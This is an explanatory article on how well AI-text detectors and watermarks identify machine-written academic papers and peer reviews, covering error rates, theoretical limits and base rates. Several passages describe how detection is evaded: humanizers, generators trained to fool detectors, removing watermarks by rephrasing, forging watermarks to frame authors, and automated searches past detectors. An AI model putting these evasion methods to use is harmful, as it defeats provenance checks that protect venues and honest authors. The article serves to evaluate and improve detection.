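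Detectors performed worst, and least consistently, on text that had been through commercial humanizers. When Karr and colleagues ran their machine-written abstracts through one, Pangram and GPTZero each flagged 4% or fewer. Saha and colleagues used a tool from the same company on fully generated reviews, and Pangram still labelled 44.6% as AI and another 48.2% as mixed. The abstracts' short length, about 230 words on average, and software changes between the two studies may each explain part of the difference. Neither result shows that the humanized text was good, and Karr and colleagues did not check whether the abstracts kept their scientific meaning.

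### Text that a person wrote and a model edited

Many venues allow authors or reviewers to polish their prose with a model, and even the best detectors make mistakes on polished text that a conference would notice. Saha and colleagues told models to improve the grammar, flow and clarity of human-written reviews while preserving the technical content, and discarded any result more than 1.25 times as long as the original. The commercial detectors classified the polished reviews as follows.

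| Verdict on polished reviews | Pangram | GPTZero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Mixed | 22.2% | 86.1% |
| Human | 74.7% | 10.5% |

At a venue that allows polishing, the errors are in the top row. If reviewers had polished all 75,000 or so reviews at NeurIPS 2025, an error rate of about 3% would have meant about 2,250 wrongful accusations. The rate, and so a reviewer's risk of being wrongly accused, also depended on which model did the polishing. Pangram labelled 0.5% of the reviews polished by GPT-5 as AI, but 5.5% of those polished by Qwen-3-30B, an open model. For GPTZero, the range was 1.3% to 9.2%.

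Careless prompting adds to the risk. When Saha and colleagues attached the paper, left out the instruction to preserve content, or set a generous word limit, the models sometimes added new points to the review unasked. Pangram labelled around 20% of such reviews as AI. The reviewers in this scenario meant to follow the rules, but whether they broke them is debatable.

Karr and colleagues report much higher flagging rates for what they call light edits. Pangram flagged 64.4% of the edited abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and 80.1% of those from 2023 to 2025, while GPTZero flagged 37.6% and 48.5%. Varying the threshold between 0.4 and 0.6 made little difference.

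Most of the gap between 3% and 64% probably comes from how heavily the models edited the text. Karr and colleagues asked for better, more human-sounding prose with at least some changes, which they acknowledge goes beyond correcting grammar. Their prompt may be closer to what authors type than Saha and colleagues' careful one, but I would not call the result light editing. They also counted every score of 0.5 or more as a flag, while Saha and colleagues counted only the verdict "AI". I think that the error rate on permitted editing rises steeply with the amount of editing, and that "polishing" covers a large part of that range.

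Yu and colleagues saw the same steep rise when they had GPT-4o edit human reviews at four levels of intensity. With the threshold set for 1% false positives, Anchor flagged 2.6% of the reviews at the lowest level, 9.7% at the third and 82.3% at the highest.

Saha and colleagues conclude that a complete ban on language models would be easier to enforce than a rule that allows polishing, since a venue could also act on "mixed" verdicts. They concede that Pangram would still miss the 74.7% of polished reviews that it labels human. A ban enforced this way could also put people who used no model at greater risk of being wrongly flagged. Epoch AI saw no "mixed" verdict on any of its 495 human passages. But *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), which ran Pangram and GPTZero on university application essays from before ChatGPT, reports that Pangram's false positives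 rose sharply once "mixed" counted as a flag. GPTZero's rose about tenfold when the researchers also accepted less confident verdicts.

### Differences between disciplines

Some of the abstracts from 2023 to 2025 in Karr and colleagues' study will have been written with a model's help, but it is unknown which ones. Overall, Pangram flagged 14.9% of the published versions and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. These are flag rates, not error rates, and they differ greatly between fields.

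| Abstracts from 2023–2025 | As published: Pangram | As published: GPTZero | After a model's edit: Pangram | After a model's edit: GPTZero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemistry | 2.1% | 1.1% | 73.7% | 46.3% |
| Computer science | 9.6% | 6.0% | 69.9% | 36.1% |
| Political science | 24.1% | 15.2% | 86.1% | 54.4% |
| Theology | 26.6% | 15.2% | 92.4% | 58.2% |

The older abstracts suggest that the first two columns don't show a bias against the humanities and social sciences. Pangram flagged 21 of the 79 recent theology abstracts but none of the 74 from 2013 to 2015. If it tended to mistake human-written theology for AI text, it should have flagged some of the older abstracts too. Most of the recent flags therefore probably reflect real use of models, although human style may also have drifted towards that of chatbots.

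The last two columns do show a different kind of bias. Although the same model edited all of these abstracts with the same instructions, Pangram flagged 92.4% in theology and 73.7% in chemistry, so a chemist who used a model is less likely to be flagged than a theologian who used it in the same way. Karr and colleagues found that scores tended to be higher for text with many long words and common academic vocabulary, and lower for text with more numbers and symbols. That could explain the pattern, though their correlations pool human and machine text and do not establish a cause. But the difference in sensitivity is far too small to produce flag rates of 2% and 27% if fields used models equally.

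Nakajima and Mizuno also found that Pangram's miss rate varied by field. Averaged over their 23 models, Pangram classified 45.2% of rewritten health science abstracts as human, but only 26.5% of social science ones. Life science abstracts (33.4%) and physical science abstracts (31.4%) fell in between. A publisher comparing flag rates across its journals would need to correct for these differences before concluding that one field uses models more than another.

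### What human readers can judge

Venues that distrust detector scores usually ask a person to check. In *Can You Catch AI-Written Reviews?*, a Chicago Booth Review podcast, Jabarian says that people are bad at spotting AI text on their own and that this is why detectors are in demand. Readers with long experience of AI text should do better, but even they have difficulty judging how much a model contributed. The three experienced readers who ranked edited texts for the EditLens study agreed only moderately.

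Even readers who can see the original draft don't always agree on whether a model added content or only polished the text. Two members of Saha and colleagues' team compared 50 polished reviews with the human drafts and judged whether the model had added any technical content. Their agreement was 0.68, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. An editor sees only the finished text and would presumably do worse.

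People are better placed to notice what a text lacks. Yu and colleagues read 32 reviews of five ICLR papers, half written by people and half by GPT-4o. The human reviews usually referred to specific sections, tables or results, and often pointed out missing references or challenged novelty by citing earlier work. None of GPT-4o's reviews cited a specific related paper, and most made similar generic criticisms. The sample is tiny and the model is old, so these signs may already be out of date. But an area chair who discounts a review for being generic can give a reason the reviewer can answer.

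### What a flag is worth

How far an area chair or editor can trust a flag depends on the base rate as well as on the detector. If b is the base rate, f the false positive rate and c the share of machine-written papers that the detector catches, then

share of flags that are wrong = f(1 − b) / (f(1 − b) + cb)

If a conference receives 20,000 submissions and models wrote 10% of them, a detector that catches 90% of machine-written papers flags 1,800 of those 2,000. It also flags some of the 18,000 papers that people wrote.

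| Base rate | False positive rate | Machine-written papers flagged | Human papers flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.1% | 1,800 | 18 | 1% |
| 10% | 1% | 1,800 | 180 | 9% |
| 10% | 5% | 1,800 | 900 | 33% |
| 1% | 1% | 180 | 198 | 52% |

Even with a false positive rate of 1%, more than half of a detector's flags are wrong when only 1% of papers are machine-written. Catching more of the machine-written papers would barely help. If the detector in the last row caught all 200, about half of its flags would still be wrong, because humans wrote nearly all the papers it screens.

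With the rate that Pangram achieved on PNAS abstracts, 0.02%, this problem almost disappears. The detector would flag about 4 human papers, and even at a base rate of 1% only about 2% of flags would be wrong. (This assumes that the rate holds for whole papers and for later versions of the software. Pangram retired the version that Nakajima and Mizuno tested in September 2026, and Chicago Booth, the business school where Jabarian and Imas work, reports that they recommend regular audits for this sort of reason.)

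But the calculation treats every paper as either human-written or machine-written. Suppose instead that the venue allows polishing, and that of the 20,000 papers, models wrote 2,000, authors polished 8,000 with a model, and 10,000 had no AI help. At its 0.02% false positive rate, Pangram would wrongly flag 2 of the unassisted papers. If it labels polished papers as AI as often as it did polished reviews, 3.1% of the time, it would wrongly flag another 248. About 12% of all flags would be wrong, almost all of them on papers whose authors had used a model as the rules allow. If authors polished 16,000 papers and only 2,000 had no AI help, the wrongful flags would double to about 496, or 22% of the total, with at most one on an unassisted paper.

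These figures depend on how heavily authors edit. At the 64% rate that Karr and colleagues measured on older abstracts, the 8,000 polished papers would produce more than 5,000 flags, nearly three times as many as the machine-written ones. Whatever the exact rate, as more authors use models within the rules, a detector has fewer unassisted papers to flag by mistake, and its main error becomes flagging permitted editing as generation.

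## Is there a limit in principle to what a detector can do?

Better software could lower these error rates, but only up to a point. If either a person or a model could have written a paragraph, the text alone cannot show which of them did. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) uses this observation to derive a mathematical limit on the performance of any detector, and argues that reliable detection would get harder as models improve. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) replies that even tiny differences between human and machine text add up when a detector has enough text to read.

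### The distance between two sources

Think of human writing as a lottery that produces each possible text with some probability, and of a model's writing as another lottery over the same texts. *Total variation distance*, or TV, measures how much the two lotteries differ:

TV = ½ Σ |m(x) − h(x)|

Here m(x) is the probability that the model writes text x, h(x) is the probability that a person writes it, and the sum runs over all possible texts. TV is 0 if m and h are identical and 1 if no text could come from both the model and a person.

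Suppose papers could open in only three ways. People choose them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and a model 60%, 30% and 10%. The differences are 10, 0 and 10 percentage points, so TV is 0.1. A detector that flags the first opening catches 60% of the machine papers and wrongly flags 50% of the human ones. That gap of 10 points is the largest any rule can achieve here, and in general the gap never exceeds TV:

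true positive rate ≤ false positive rate + TV

The true positive rate is the share of machine text that the detector catches. The best rule flags every text that the model is more likely to write than a person is. Its true positive rate exceeds its false positive rate by exactly the total variation distance (TV) between machine and human text, which is 10% in this example. Its false positive and false negative rates therefore add up to 1 − TV, or 90%.

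Researchers usually summarise a detector's quality with a number called AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen machine text a higher score than a randomly chosen human text, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. AUROC is also the average true positive rate over all false positive rates from 0 to 1. Applying the limit above at each of them gives Sadasivan and colleagues' theorem:

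AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between human-written and machine-written text is 0.1, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.595, and a conference that tolerates 1% false positives can catch at most 11% of machine-written text. Catching 90% at that false positive rate requires a TV of at least 0.89.

Schnell's *Who Wrote This?* (2026), a mathematical overview of the subject, notes that perfect detection requires a total variation distance (TV) of exactly 1, which means that no person could have written any of the texts a model produces. Certainty about a single paper is therefore impossible, but the error rate could still be very low.

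The same inequality means that a detector's measured success sets a minimum for TV. In Saha and colleagues' test, Pangram labelled as AI 98.3% of the reviews generated by recent models and none of the human reviews, so the TV between those two kinds of review must be around 0.98 or more. A poor result establishes much less. Pangram labelled 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's abstracts as human, which shows only that TV is at least about 0.2, since a better detector might distinguish them from human abstracts.

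The pessimistic conclusion therefore needs the further premise that TV shrinks as models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues supported it with two small experiments. In one, they trained simple neural networks to imitate an artificial language whose texts were three tokens long, so that they could calculate TV exactly. In the other, they compared web text with the output of four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019, after sorting the vocabulary into five groups so that they could estimate the probabilities. TV fell in both experiments as the models grew. This is thin evidence about research papers written by current chatbots. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) nevertheless draws the strongest conclusion, that detection is a passing phenomenon, because the goal of training a language model is to converge on human text.

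### How small differences add up

Chakraborty and colleagues accept the theorem but point out that total variation distance depends on how much text the detector sees. Their example is a Twitter account that may belong to a bot. Several hundred posts could be enough to tell, even though a single post might give almost no evidence.

A convenient measure for this calculation is the Bhattacharyya coefficient, BC = Σ √(m(x) h(x)), which is 1 when two distributions are identical and 0 when they do not overlap. (Chakraborty and colleagues use a more general version of it.) If sentences are independent of each other, the coefficients multiply, so n sentences have a coefficient of BCⁿ. TV then lies within these limits:

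1 − BCⁿ ≤ TV ≤ √(1 − BC²ⁿ)

Suppose human and machine sentences overlap by a factor of 0.99, so that a single sentence is nearly useless as evidence. A nine-page conference paper has perhaps 300 sentences, and 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The total variation distance between human and machine papers is therefore at least 0.95, and the best detector's false positive and false negative rates add up to less than 5%.

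| Independent sentences | Best detector's error rates add up to at least | and at most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 86% | 99% |
| 8 | 61% | 92% |
| 30 | 33% | 74% |
| 100 | 7% | 37% |
| 300 | 0.1% | 5% |

At this level of overlap, detecting AI writing would be hopeless in an eight-sentence abstract but easy in a full paper. Text from today's chatbots must usually differ from human writing much more than this, since Pangram and GPTZero already do well on passages of a few hundred words.

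The theorem still applies to a full paper, but it uses the total variation distance (TV) for the whole text, which can be close to 1 even if the TV of each sentence is tiny. However, longer text can't make up for improving models indefinitely. Chakraborty and colleagues estimate that the number of sentences a detector needs grows with the inverse square of the TV per sentence. If a new model halves that distance, the detector needs four times as much text, and a conference can't ask for papers four times as long to make screening easier.

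Chakraborty and colleagues also tested how length affects detection, using news and encyclopedia passages. When they gave a simple classifier two samples from the same source instead of one, its AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97. The AUROC of several existing detectors rose from near chance to about 0.9 as the passages got longer.

### Where the reply is weaker

Sentences in a paper are not independent, because they share a topic, an author and often a single prompt. The tenth "notably" is therefore weaker evidence than the first. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their result to texts in which sentences on the same topic depend on each other. Detection remains possible for any TV above zero, but it requires more text. How much more depends on how strong the dependence is and how many sentences each topic has. In practice, dependence could still make detection much less accurate. If the 300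 sentences of a paper provided only as much evidence as 30 independent ones, the best detector's error rates would add up to between 33% and 74% in the example above.

Mixed authorship also makes detection harder. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) analyses machine text in which a share α is human-like, and finds that its separation from human text shrinks to 1 − α times what it would otherwise be. The amount of text needed for the same confidence grows by a factor of 1/(1 − α)². A detector therefore needs four times as much text if half of a paper is human-like, and a hundred times as much if 90% is.

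Longer texts can even make matters worse for some honest authors. The calculation assumes a known distribution of human writing, but Schnell argues that no single distribution exists. A mathematician proving a lemma and a scientist writing carefully in a second language produce text with different distributions. If an author's habits resemble a model's, a detector based only on the average human writer will misclassify the text as AI-written, with more confidence on every added page.

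*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) traces this to an asymmetry. A developer can sample as much text as they like from a model, but human writers belong to many groups that write differently. Narrowing the population helps. Schnell cites a study by Jiang and colleagues, who built detectors specifically for essays from the GRE, a standardised test for graduate school applicants. The detectors separated human essays from ChatGPT's almost perfectly, with no sign that they penalised non-native speakers. A detector trained and tested on papers from one field may similarly be more reliable than a general one.

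Finally, the reply depends on the distance per sentence staying above zero, and a writer may try to shrink it on purpose. Ponde, Das and colleagues (2026), in *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text*, proved that, under certain conditions, repeated rewriting guided by samples of human writing can bring TV as close to zero as the writer likes. If TV reached zero, a longer paper would not help the detector.

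The theorem's conditions are demanding, though. Its main version assumes that the human writer chooses among the same phrasings as the rewriting process, and that a single number describes how human preferences differ from the model's. Real authors also differ in what they say and in what order, which this kind of rewriting leaves unchanged. Partial evasion is more plausible. In Chakraborty and colleagues' own test, automatic paraphrasing lowered one detector's performance by about 15%, but longer passages still made detection easier. The theorem does rule out a guarantee that detection will always work against a determined writer.

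### Why current models can be easy to detect

Models have improved greatly since 2023, yet commercial detectors catch most of their undisguised text because of how developers train the models. A model first learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of mostly human text, which pushes its output towards human writing. Developers then train this *base model* further, in a stage called post-training, to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. Post-training does not require the model to write like the people in the original collection.

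Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*. They gave both the same human-written openings, from scientific abstracts, fiction, opinion pieces, college essays and news, and kept only continuations about as long as the human original. Pangram flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' continuations but only 9.2% of the base models'. GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. The post-trained models' text also shared fewer and shorter word sequences with a large collection of pre-2023 web text.

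Other studies also find that post-training makes a model's text easier to detect. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF* (2025) found that training a small model on human preferences made its answers longer and more repetitive, which made them easier to detect. But text from base models can still be distinguished from human writing. In *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025), a detector trained on the output of both kinds of model was right 97.33% of the time on text from the base model, against 100% for some post-trained versions. Pangram's low flag rate on base models may be partly because its training included little text of that kind.

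These results undercut the prediction that detection must fade as models improve. Only the first stage of training aims to match human prose, so a more capable model can be just as recognisable as its predecessor. But the gap between model and human prose is a by-product of developers' choices, and they could close much of it if customers wanted less recognisable prose. Users can already narrow it through their prompts. Epoch AI found that Pangram missed a quarter of the passages in which models imitated particular scientists.

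### Marks that the generator adds

A developer can also widen the gap by hiding a statistical pattern in the text. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a scheme in which the model's software splits the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list before choosing each token, then slightly raises the probability of the green tokens. The split looks random but depends on the previous token, through a function that the developer can keep secret. The model then tends to pick a green word when several would do, but the change has almost no effect when only one word fits, as with "Obama" after "Barack".

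Someone who knows the function can reconstruct every list and count the green tokens without access to the model. If a text has T tokens, g of them green, and the green list is a share γ of the vocabulary, then

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds what chance would produce. Take a passage of 200 tokens with γ = 0.5. A person who knows nothing of the lists would use about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7. If the passage contains 130, z is about 4.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the threshold at 4, which chance alone exceeds about 3 times in 100,000. A conference that tested 20,000 human-written papers once each would expect less than one false flag.

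This false positive rate follows from the randomness of the lists, so in principle it is the same whatever the author's first language or field. Ordinary detectors don't guarantee this. Repetition can raise the rate, because a technical term that recurs fifty times would count as fifty green tokens if it were on the list. Counting each repeated phrase once solves this.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected the watermark in 98.4% of 200-token passages from a small open model. Most failures were passages that left little choice of words, often because the model was reproducing memorised text. Formulas and standard descriptions of methods would presumably carry a weak mark for the same reason, but a full paper has plenty of other sentences. The mark also survives moderate editing. Even if an editor who knew the lists changed 200 tokens out of 1,000 in the most damaging way, z would still be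 about 6.3. Rewriting the whole text with another model removes the mark far more effectively, as Sadasivan and colleagues showed. They also inferred enough of the hidden pattern to write text that the detector wrongly attributed to the model, so a malicious person could frame an author.

Watermarks were largely a research topic until recently. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to make generated text detectable by machine, with an exception for very short texts. ACS, Australia's professional body for computing, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft have agreed to the accompanying voluntary code of practice.

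Google has marked text from its Gemini models since 2024, according to Every's *Claude's Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026). Anthropic uses a version of Google's method, which relies on a secret key to favour some words over others. *Claude will hide a watermark in your AI-written text* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that every new Claude model since 2 August marks its text worldwide, and that Anthropic promised to add marking to older models during a transition period. Providers had until 2 December to make their older models comply, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026).

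OpenAI has been more cautious. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* that in October 2026 the company announced watermarks for text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU only. Developers who build on its models can choose whether to switch them on. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarks "early technologies with significant limitations" and offers the detector to researchers first. A conference would need a detector from each provider, and text from an author using ChatGPT in Boston would have no watermark to detect.

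Gaps in coverage limit watermarking more than the statistics do. Sadasivan and colleagues noted in 2023 that watermarks would have to cover all the major generators, because people could otherwise avoid them by using an unmarked model. Anyone can run an open-weight model on their own hardware without a watermark. In *Introducing SynthID Text* (2024), Hugging Face offered Google's method to developers of such models as an optional feature. Raschka, a machine learning researcher, points out that an unmarked model can also remove the Claude watermark by rephrasing the text, though possibly with some loss of quality. A watermark is therefore strong evidence that a particular model produced the words, but its absence is not evidence that a person wrote them.

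A watermark also cannot show whether the author broke a rule. Axios warns that a human draft could pick one up when someone uses Claude only to clean up or translate it. The watermark's strength should depend roughly on how many words the model chose, which is few when it corrects commas and nearly all when it translates a paper. At a venue that permits translation, a watermark detector could therefore flag many authors who followed the rules and miss anyone who generated a whole paper with a model that doesn't watermark its text.

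## Do detectors keep up when models change and writers adapt?

The mathematical limit on detection depends on how much machine text differs from human text, and only measurement can show whether that difference is shrinking. A detector keeps pace if it still catches unedited text from the newest models, text that a model and a person have both worked on, and text written to avoid detection. These tests are only meaningful at a fixed false positive rate. Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026), in *SnapJudge*, found that Pangram 4 caught 32% of machine-written mathematical proofs at its normal settings and 66% when they lowered the threshold until it flagged 0.1% of human passages.

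### Where detectors started

OpenAI released a classifier for AI-written text in January 2023. The company reported that it caught 26% of machine-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text, and withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy. According to Indicator's *What I learned running an adversarial test on an AI text detector*, a widely cited 2023 study tested 14 other detectors and judged them "neither accurate nor reliable". Detectors were also already known to struggle with new models. In *On the Zero-Shot Generalization of Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Pu, Zhang and colleagues trained each detector on text from one model, and none worked on text from all the other models.

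In 2024 Dugan and colleagues published RAID, a benchmark of more than six million texts covering different models, subjects and generation settings, with some passages altered to mislead detectors. Wang and colleagues cite it among the large benchmarks on which detectors became much less accurate when any of these factors changed. Newer detectors do far better on RAID. Huang and colleagues measured a detection rate of 85% for a version of EditLens on the chatbot-written part of the benchmark, at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

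### Unedited text from new models

A detector can fail on text from a model it was not trained on. In *Hitting a Moving Target*, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) trained small detectors, each on sentences from scientific abstracts that a single language model had rewritten. The detectors nearly always caught at least 89% of sentences from the model they were trained on, but one trained on text from Llama 3.3 caught only 55% of sentences from another open model, gpt-oss-120b. Detectors trained on one of Google's Gemini models did better on other Gemini models, presumably because models from the same family write alike.

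Detector companies respond to new models by retraining. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, and Pangram had an updated detector out by 17 May. GPT-5, released in August 2025, caused less trouble. GPTZero reported catching 95% of GPT-5 text with a 1% false positive rate before training on any of it, and more than 97% after an update that month. Emi (2025), in *Do AI Detectors Work Against GPT-5?*, claimed that Pangram was the only detector to recognise GPT-5 reliably without special training. The vendors made all of these measurements themselves.

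GPT-5.4 caused a longer gap in detection. Shortly after its release on 5 March 2026, Ren and colleagues had it rewrite 100 abstracts. Pangram flagged only 34% of them as AI-written or AI-assisted, although it was near-perfect on older models. At the time, Pangram reported detecting 99.5% of the same model's text. Ren and colleagues suggest that the length of their texts or their unfamiliar prompt may explain the difference. But when Pangram released version 3.3, it acknowledged that some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models had been passing as human. An update in May caught far more of the GPT-5.4 abstracts. Epoch AI tested that version in June, and it caught every passage written from a short request, including those by the newer GPT-5.5.

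The delay was about two months, but a conference receives all its papers within a few days. If a popular model comes out a few weeks before the deadline, the detector may be at its weakest when the chairs need to screen submissions.

The evidence from autumn 2026 is mixed. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on about 36,000 documents from 24 public collections, including peer reviews and academic writing. Pangram 4.1 caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts and flagged none of the 9,687 trustworthy human texts in English. One of the researchers works for Pangram. OpenAI's detector had caught 26% of machine-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones, so the improvement is large even allowing for the different texts.

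Huang and colleagues got a much worse result on technical writing. They removed a passage from an old paper, gave a model the rest, and asked it to write the missing part in the same style. The table shows the share of these model-written passages that Pangram 4 and SnapJudge caught. Huang and colleagues built SnapJudge, which works from an image of the page and so keeps the layout of formulas. Both detectors had false positive rates of about 0.005%, although Pangram's rate is the company's own figure.

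| Detector and passage | Five earlier leading models | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pangram 4, proofs | 32% | 11% | 15% |
| Pangram 4, prose | 69% | 21% | 22% |
| SnapJudge, proofs | 78% | 20% | 43% |
| SnapJudge, prose | 86% | 22% | 27% |
| SnapJudge after retraining, proofs | not reported | 75% | 59% |
| SnapJudge after retraining, prose | not reported | 64% | 60% |

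Retraining on only 1,150 passages from the two new models, about 1.5% of the training data, repaired at least part of the large loss.

The gap between 97% and about 20% probably comes from differences in the texts tested. Desai and colleagues' documents averaged 751 words and were mostly ordinary prose. Huang and colleagues used single passages, often full of formulas, that had to match a human author's style, and they found Pangram especially weak on short passages. A conference screens whole papers, which gives the detector more chances to find AI text. If Pangram flags a fifth of the passages in a fully generated paper, the paper will score about 20%, well above what a human paper would normally get but too low for a venue that rejects only very high scores.

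Desai and colleagues also asked general-purpose chatbots to act as detectors. Gemini 4 Carbon matched Pangram 4.1, catching 97% of machine-written texts and flagging one human text. The best models have improved quickly at this task, and across 61 models accuracy correlated strongly with general ability. Karr and colleagues had found much worse results with GPT-5 Nano, a small model that flagged nearly half of the human abstracts. Weaker models are still unsafe to use as detectors. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, misjudged about 14% of the human texts in a smaller sample.

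### Text that people and models both worked on

A detector should treat edited text according to the venue's rule, which at many venues means letting polished text through and catching generated text. A detector with only two categories, human and AI, struggles with this. Huang and colleagues ran their detector, SnapJudge, on peer reviews that Saha and colleagues assembled, and it flagged many human reviews that a model had only polished. When they raised its threshold until it flagged at most 1% of the polished reviews, it caught only 12% of the reviews that recent models had generated.

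Huang and colleagues improved their detectors a great deal by training new versions on three categories of passage (human, polished and generated) instead of two. In the same test of reviews by recent models, the new SnapJudge labelled 96.5% of the generated reviews as AI-generated. It gave that label to 0.4% of the polished reviews, compared with 3.1% for Pangram, and to none of the human ones.

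The results on real papers are harder to interpret. In any month, the detectors classified at most 1.1% of passages from recent preprints as polished and up to 31.1% as generated. Huang and colleagues conclude that people now use models for much more than polishing. But real polishing may differ from the single instruction they used to create their training examples, and the software may misclassify it. Nobody can check, because the preprints' original drafts are not public. Huang and colleagues' online demonstration currently reports polished text as human.

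PeerReveal (Li, Duarte and Li, 2026) is a detector that compares the claims in a peer review with those in AI reviews of the same paper, and sorts reviews into human, AI-rewritten and AI-generated. Li and colleagues deliberately made the task harder by automatically searching for varied ways of producing reviews that would be difficult to classify but still useful to authors. Their test set has 5,430 reviews from machine learning, the journal Nature Communications, and psychology and social science papers in the journal PeerJ. PeerReveal correctly labelled 91.4% of the AI-generated reviews, but also labelled 8.4% of the rewritten reviews and 1.7% of the human ones as AI-generated.

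Experiments with PeerReveal also suggest that a new way of using a model can matter more than a new model. A version trained only on machine learning reviews had an F1 score of 96 on the models and prompts it had trained on, where 100 means every review is labelled correctly. It scored 93 on unfamiliar models, and 88 when the prompts were unfamiliar too. On the machine learning part of the harder test set, it scored 48.

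Research teams can disagree about whether a text counts as AI-written. To make their rewritten reviews, Li and colleagues had one model extract notes from a human review and a second model write a full review from the notes. They count the result as human judgement in a model's words. Saha and colleagues treated much the same process as AI generation, so a detector that satisfied one team would fail the other's test.

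Some researchers would avoid the problem by asking who had the ideas. Desai and colleagues asked chatbots to judge separately who was behind a text's ideas and its prose. GPT-6.1 Sol correctly identified the source of the ideas 90% of the time, compared with 87% for IdeaLens, a detector built for the purpose. The difficult case is a person writing up a model's ideas in their own words. On a small sample, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised 98% of such texts and Gemini 4 Argon only 30%. But these were stories, and a research paper's ideas may be harder to trace.

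### Text made to avoid detection

Li and colleagues also trained small language models, one for each field, to write reviews that detectors would misclassify. A separate model checked that the reviews were still coherent and useful. The team then ran thirteen detectors on reviews of papers not used in training. The table shows the share of machine-written reviews that four of the detectors failed to label as AI, before and after the generators' training.

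| Detector | Missed at 1% false positives, before | After | Missed at 5% false positives, before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anchor | 76% | 99.7% | 42% | 95% |
| EditLens | 60% | 88% | 0.3% | 41% |
| PeerReveal | 6% | 72% | 0% | 49% |
| RoBERTa, trained on evasive reviews | 0.9% | 43% | 0.9% | 43% |

The EditLens result shows that text that evades one set of detectors can also evade others, because the generators had not trained against EditLens. At the 1% setting, the share of reviews it missed rose by 34 percentage points in machine learning, 16 in Nature Communications and 31 in PeerJ. The rise was smallest for Nature Communications because EditLens already missed 84% of those reviews, and it then missed all of them.

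RoBERTa, an older language model that Li and colleagues turned into a classifier, missed the fewest reviews at the 1% setting, an average of 43%. It missed 63% of the evasive reviews in machine learning, 4% in Nature Communications and none in PeerJ. Training a detector on evasive text thus nearly solved the problem in two fields but failed in the third. The two good results rest on only 50 reviews each, and Li and colleagues ran a single round, so they did not test generators adapted to the improved detectors. They concede that someone can always train a generator against a fixed detector.

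They did not test Pangram's current commercial product or GPTZero. Ren and colleagues found that Pangram caught 96% of abstracts that a model had rewritten in the ordinary way, but only 27% of those produced to evade it. In Karr and colleagues' test of commercial humanizers, Pangram and GPTZero flagged 4% or fewer of the humanized abstracts.

Vendors can also train detectors on humanized text. *One pager brief on Pangram Labs*, a forum post that reproduces a study's results, gives Pangram's detection rate on humanized text as 73% before such training and 94% after it, compared with 35% for GPTZero. GPTZero complains that published tests often treat detectors as if they never changed. The complaint is fair because any result, good or bad, may describe software that its makers have already replaced.

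Ren and colleagues propose a detector that adapts to the texts it is screening. They train a classifier to tell verified human writing from a set of unsorted incoming texts. The human texts in the incoming set resemble the verified ones, so any texts the classifier can still separate from the verified writing are probably machine-written. The method works because many people use the same few models and tools, which makes their texts alike. A conference with thousands of submissions would have a suitable set of texts.

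They tested the idea over three rounds, with a new attempt at evasion in each. In the last round the adaptive detector caught 99% of the evasive sentences, while a conventional detector they retrained after every round caught 49%. But their accuracy figures imply that both detectors also flagged about a tenth of the human sentences. No conference could accept that rate, and the results do not show how much of the adaptive detector's advantage would remain at a false positive rate of 0.1% or lower.

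### What each side has to spend

A venue's detector has to work on every model an author might use and in every field the venue covers, while keeping its false positive rate tiny across all of them. Desai and colleagues' selection of leading models alone includes 72 released between July 2024 and November 2026, more than two a month.

Computing is a relatively small expense in detection. Ren and colleagues trained their small detectors in about 20 minutes each on one graphics processor. At Pangram 4.1's list price of $0.05 per 100 words, checking 20,000 papers of 6,000 words each would cost about $60,000, and Desai and colleagues' figures suggest that a chatbot could check them for less than a tenth of that.

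Reliable examples of human writing are harder to get. Developers rely on texts from before ChatGPT, which become less representative of current writing every year. Ren and colleagues trained a detector on abstracts from 2010, and it wrongly flagged about 14% of human sentences from that year and 27% of those from 2020. Liang and colleagues' mixture method had the same weakness, attributing 15.1% of sentences from 2020 to a model. Pangram's estimates for recent papers don't seem to have drifted in this way, perhaps because it trains on far more text. Still, new writing that is certainly human will be expensive, since companies would have to pay people to write it and make sure they didn't use a model.

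The writer needs only one text to pass. Vendors let the public use their detectors, so a writer can check a text before submitting it. Ren and colleagues describe this as a timing disadvantage, because the company must commit to a version and the writer then responds to it. Retraining made evasion more laborious in their experiment, but an automated search still needed only 10 attempts to get past Pangram, and 35 to get past a conventional detector in the last round, which is very little work for a machine.

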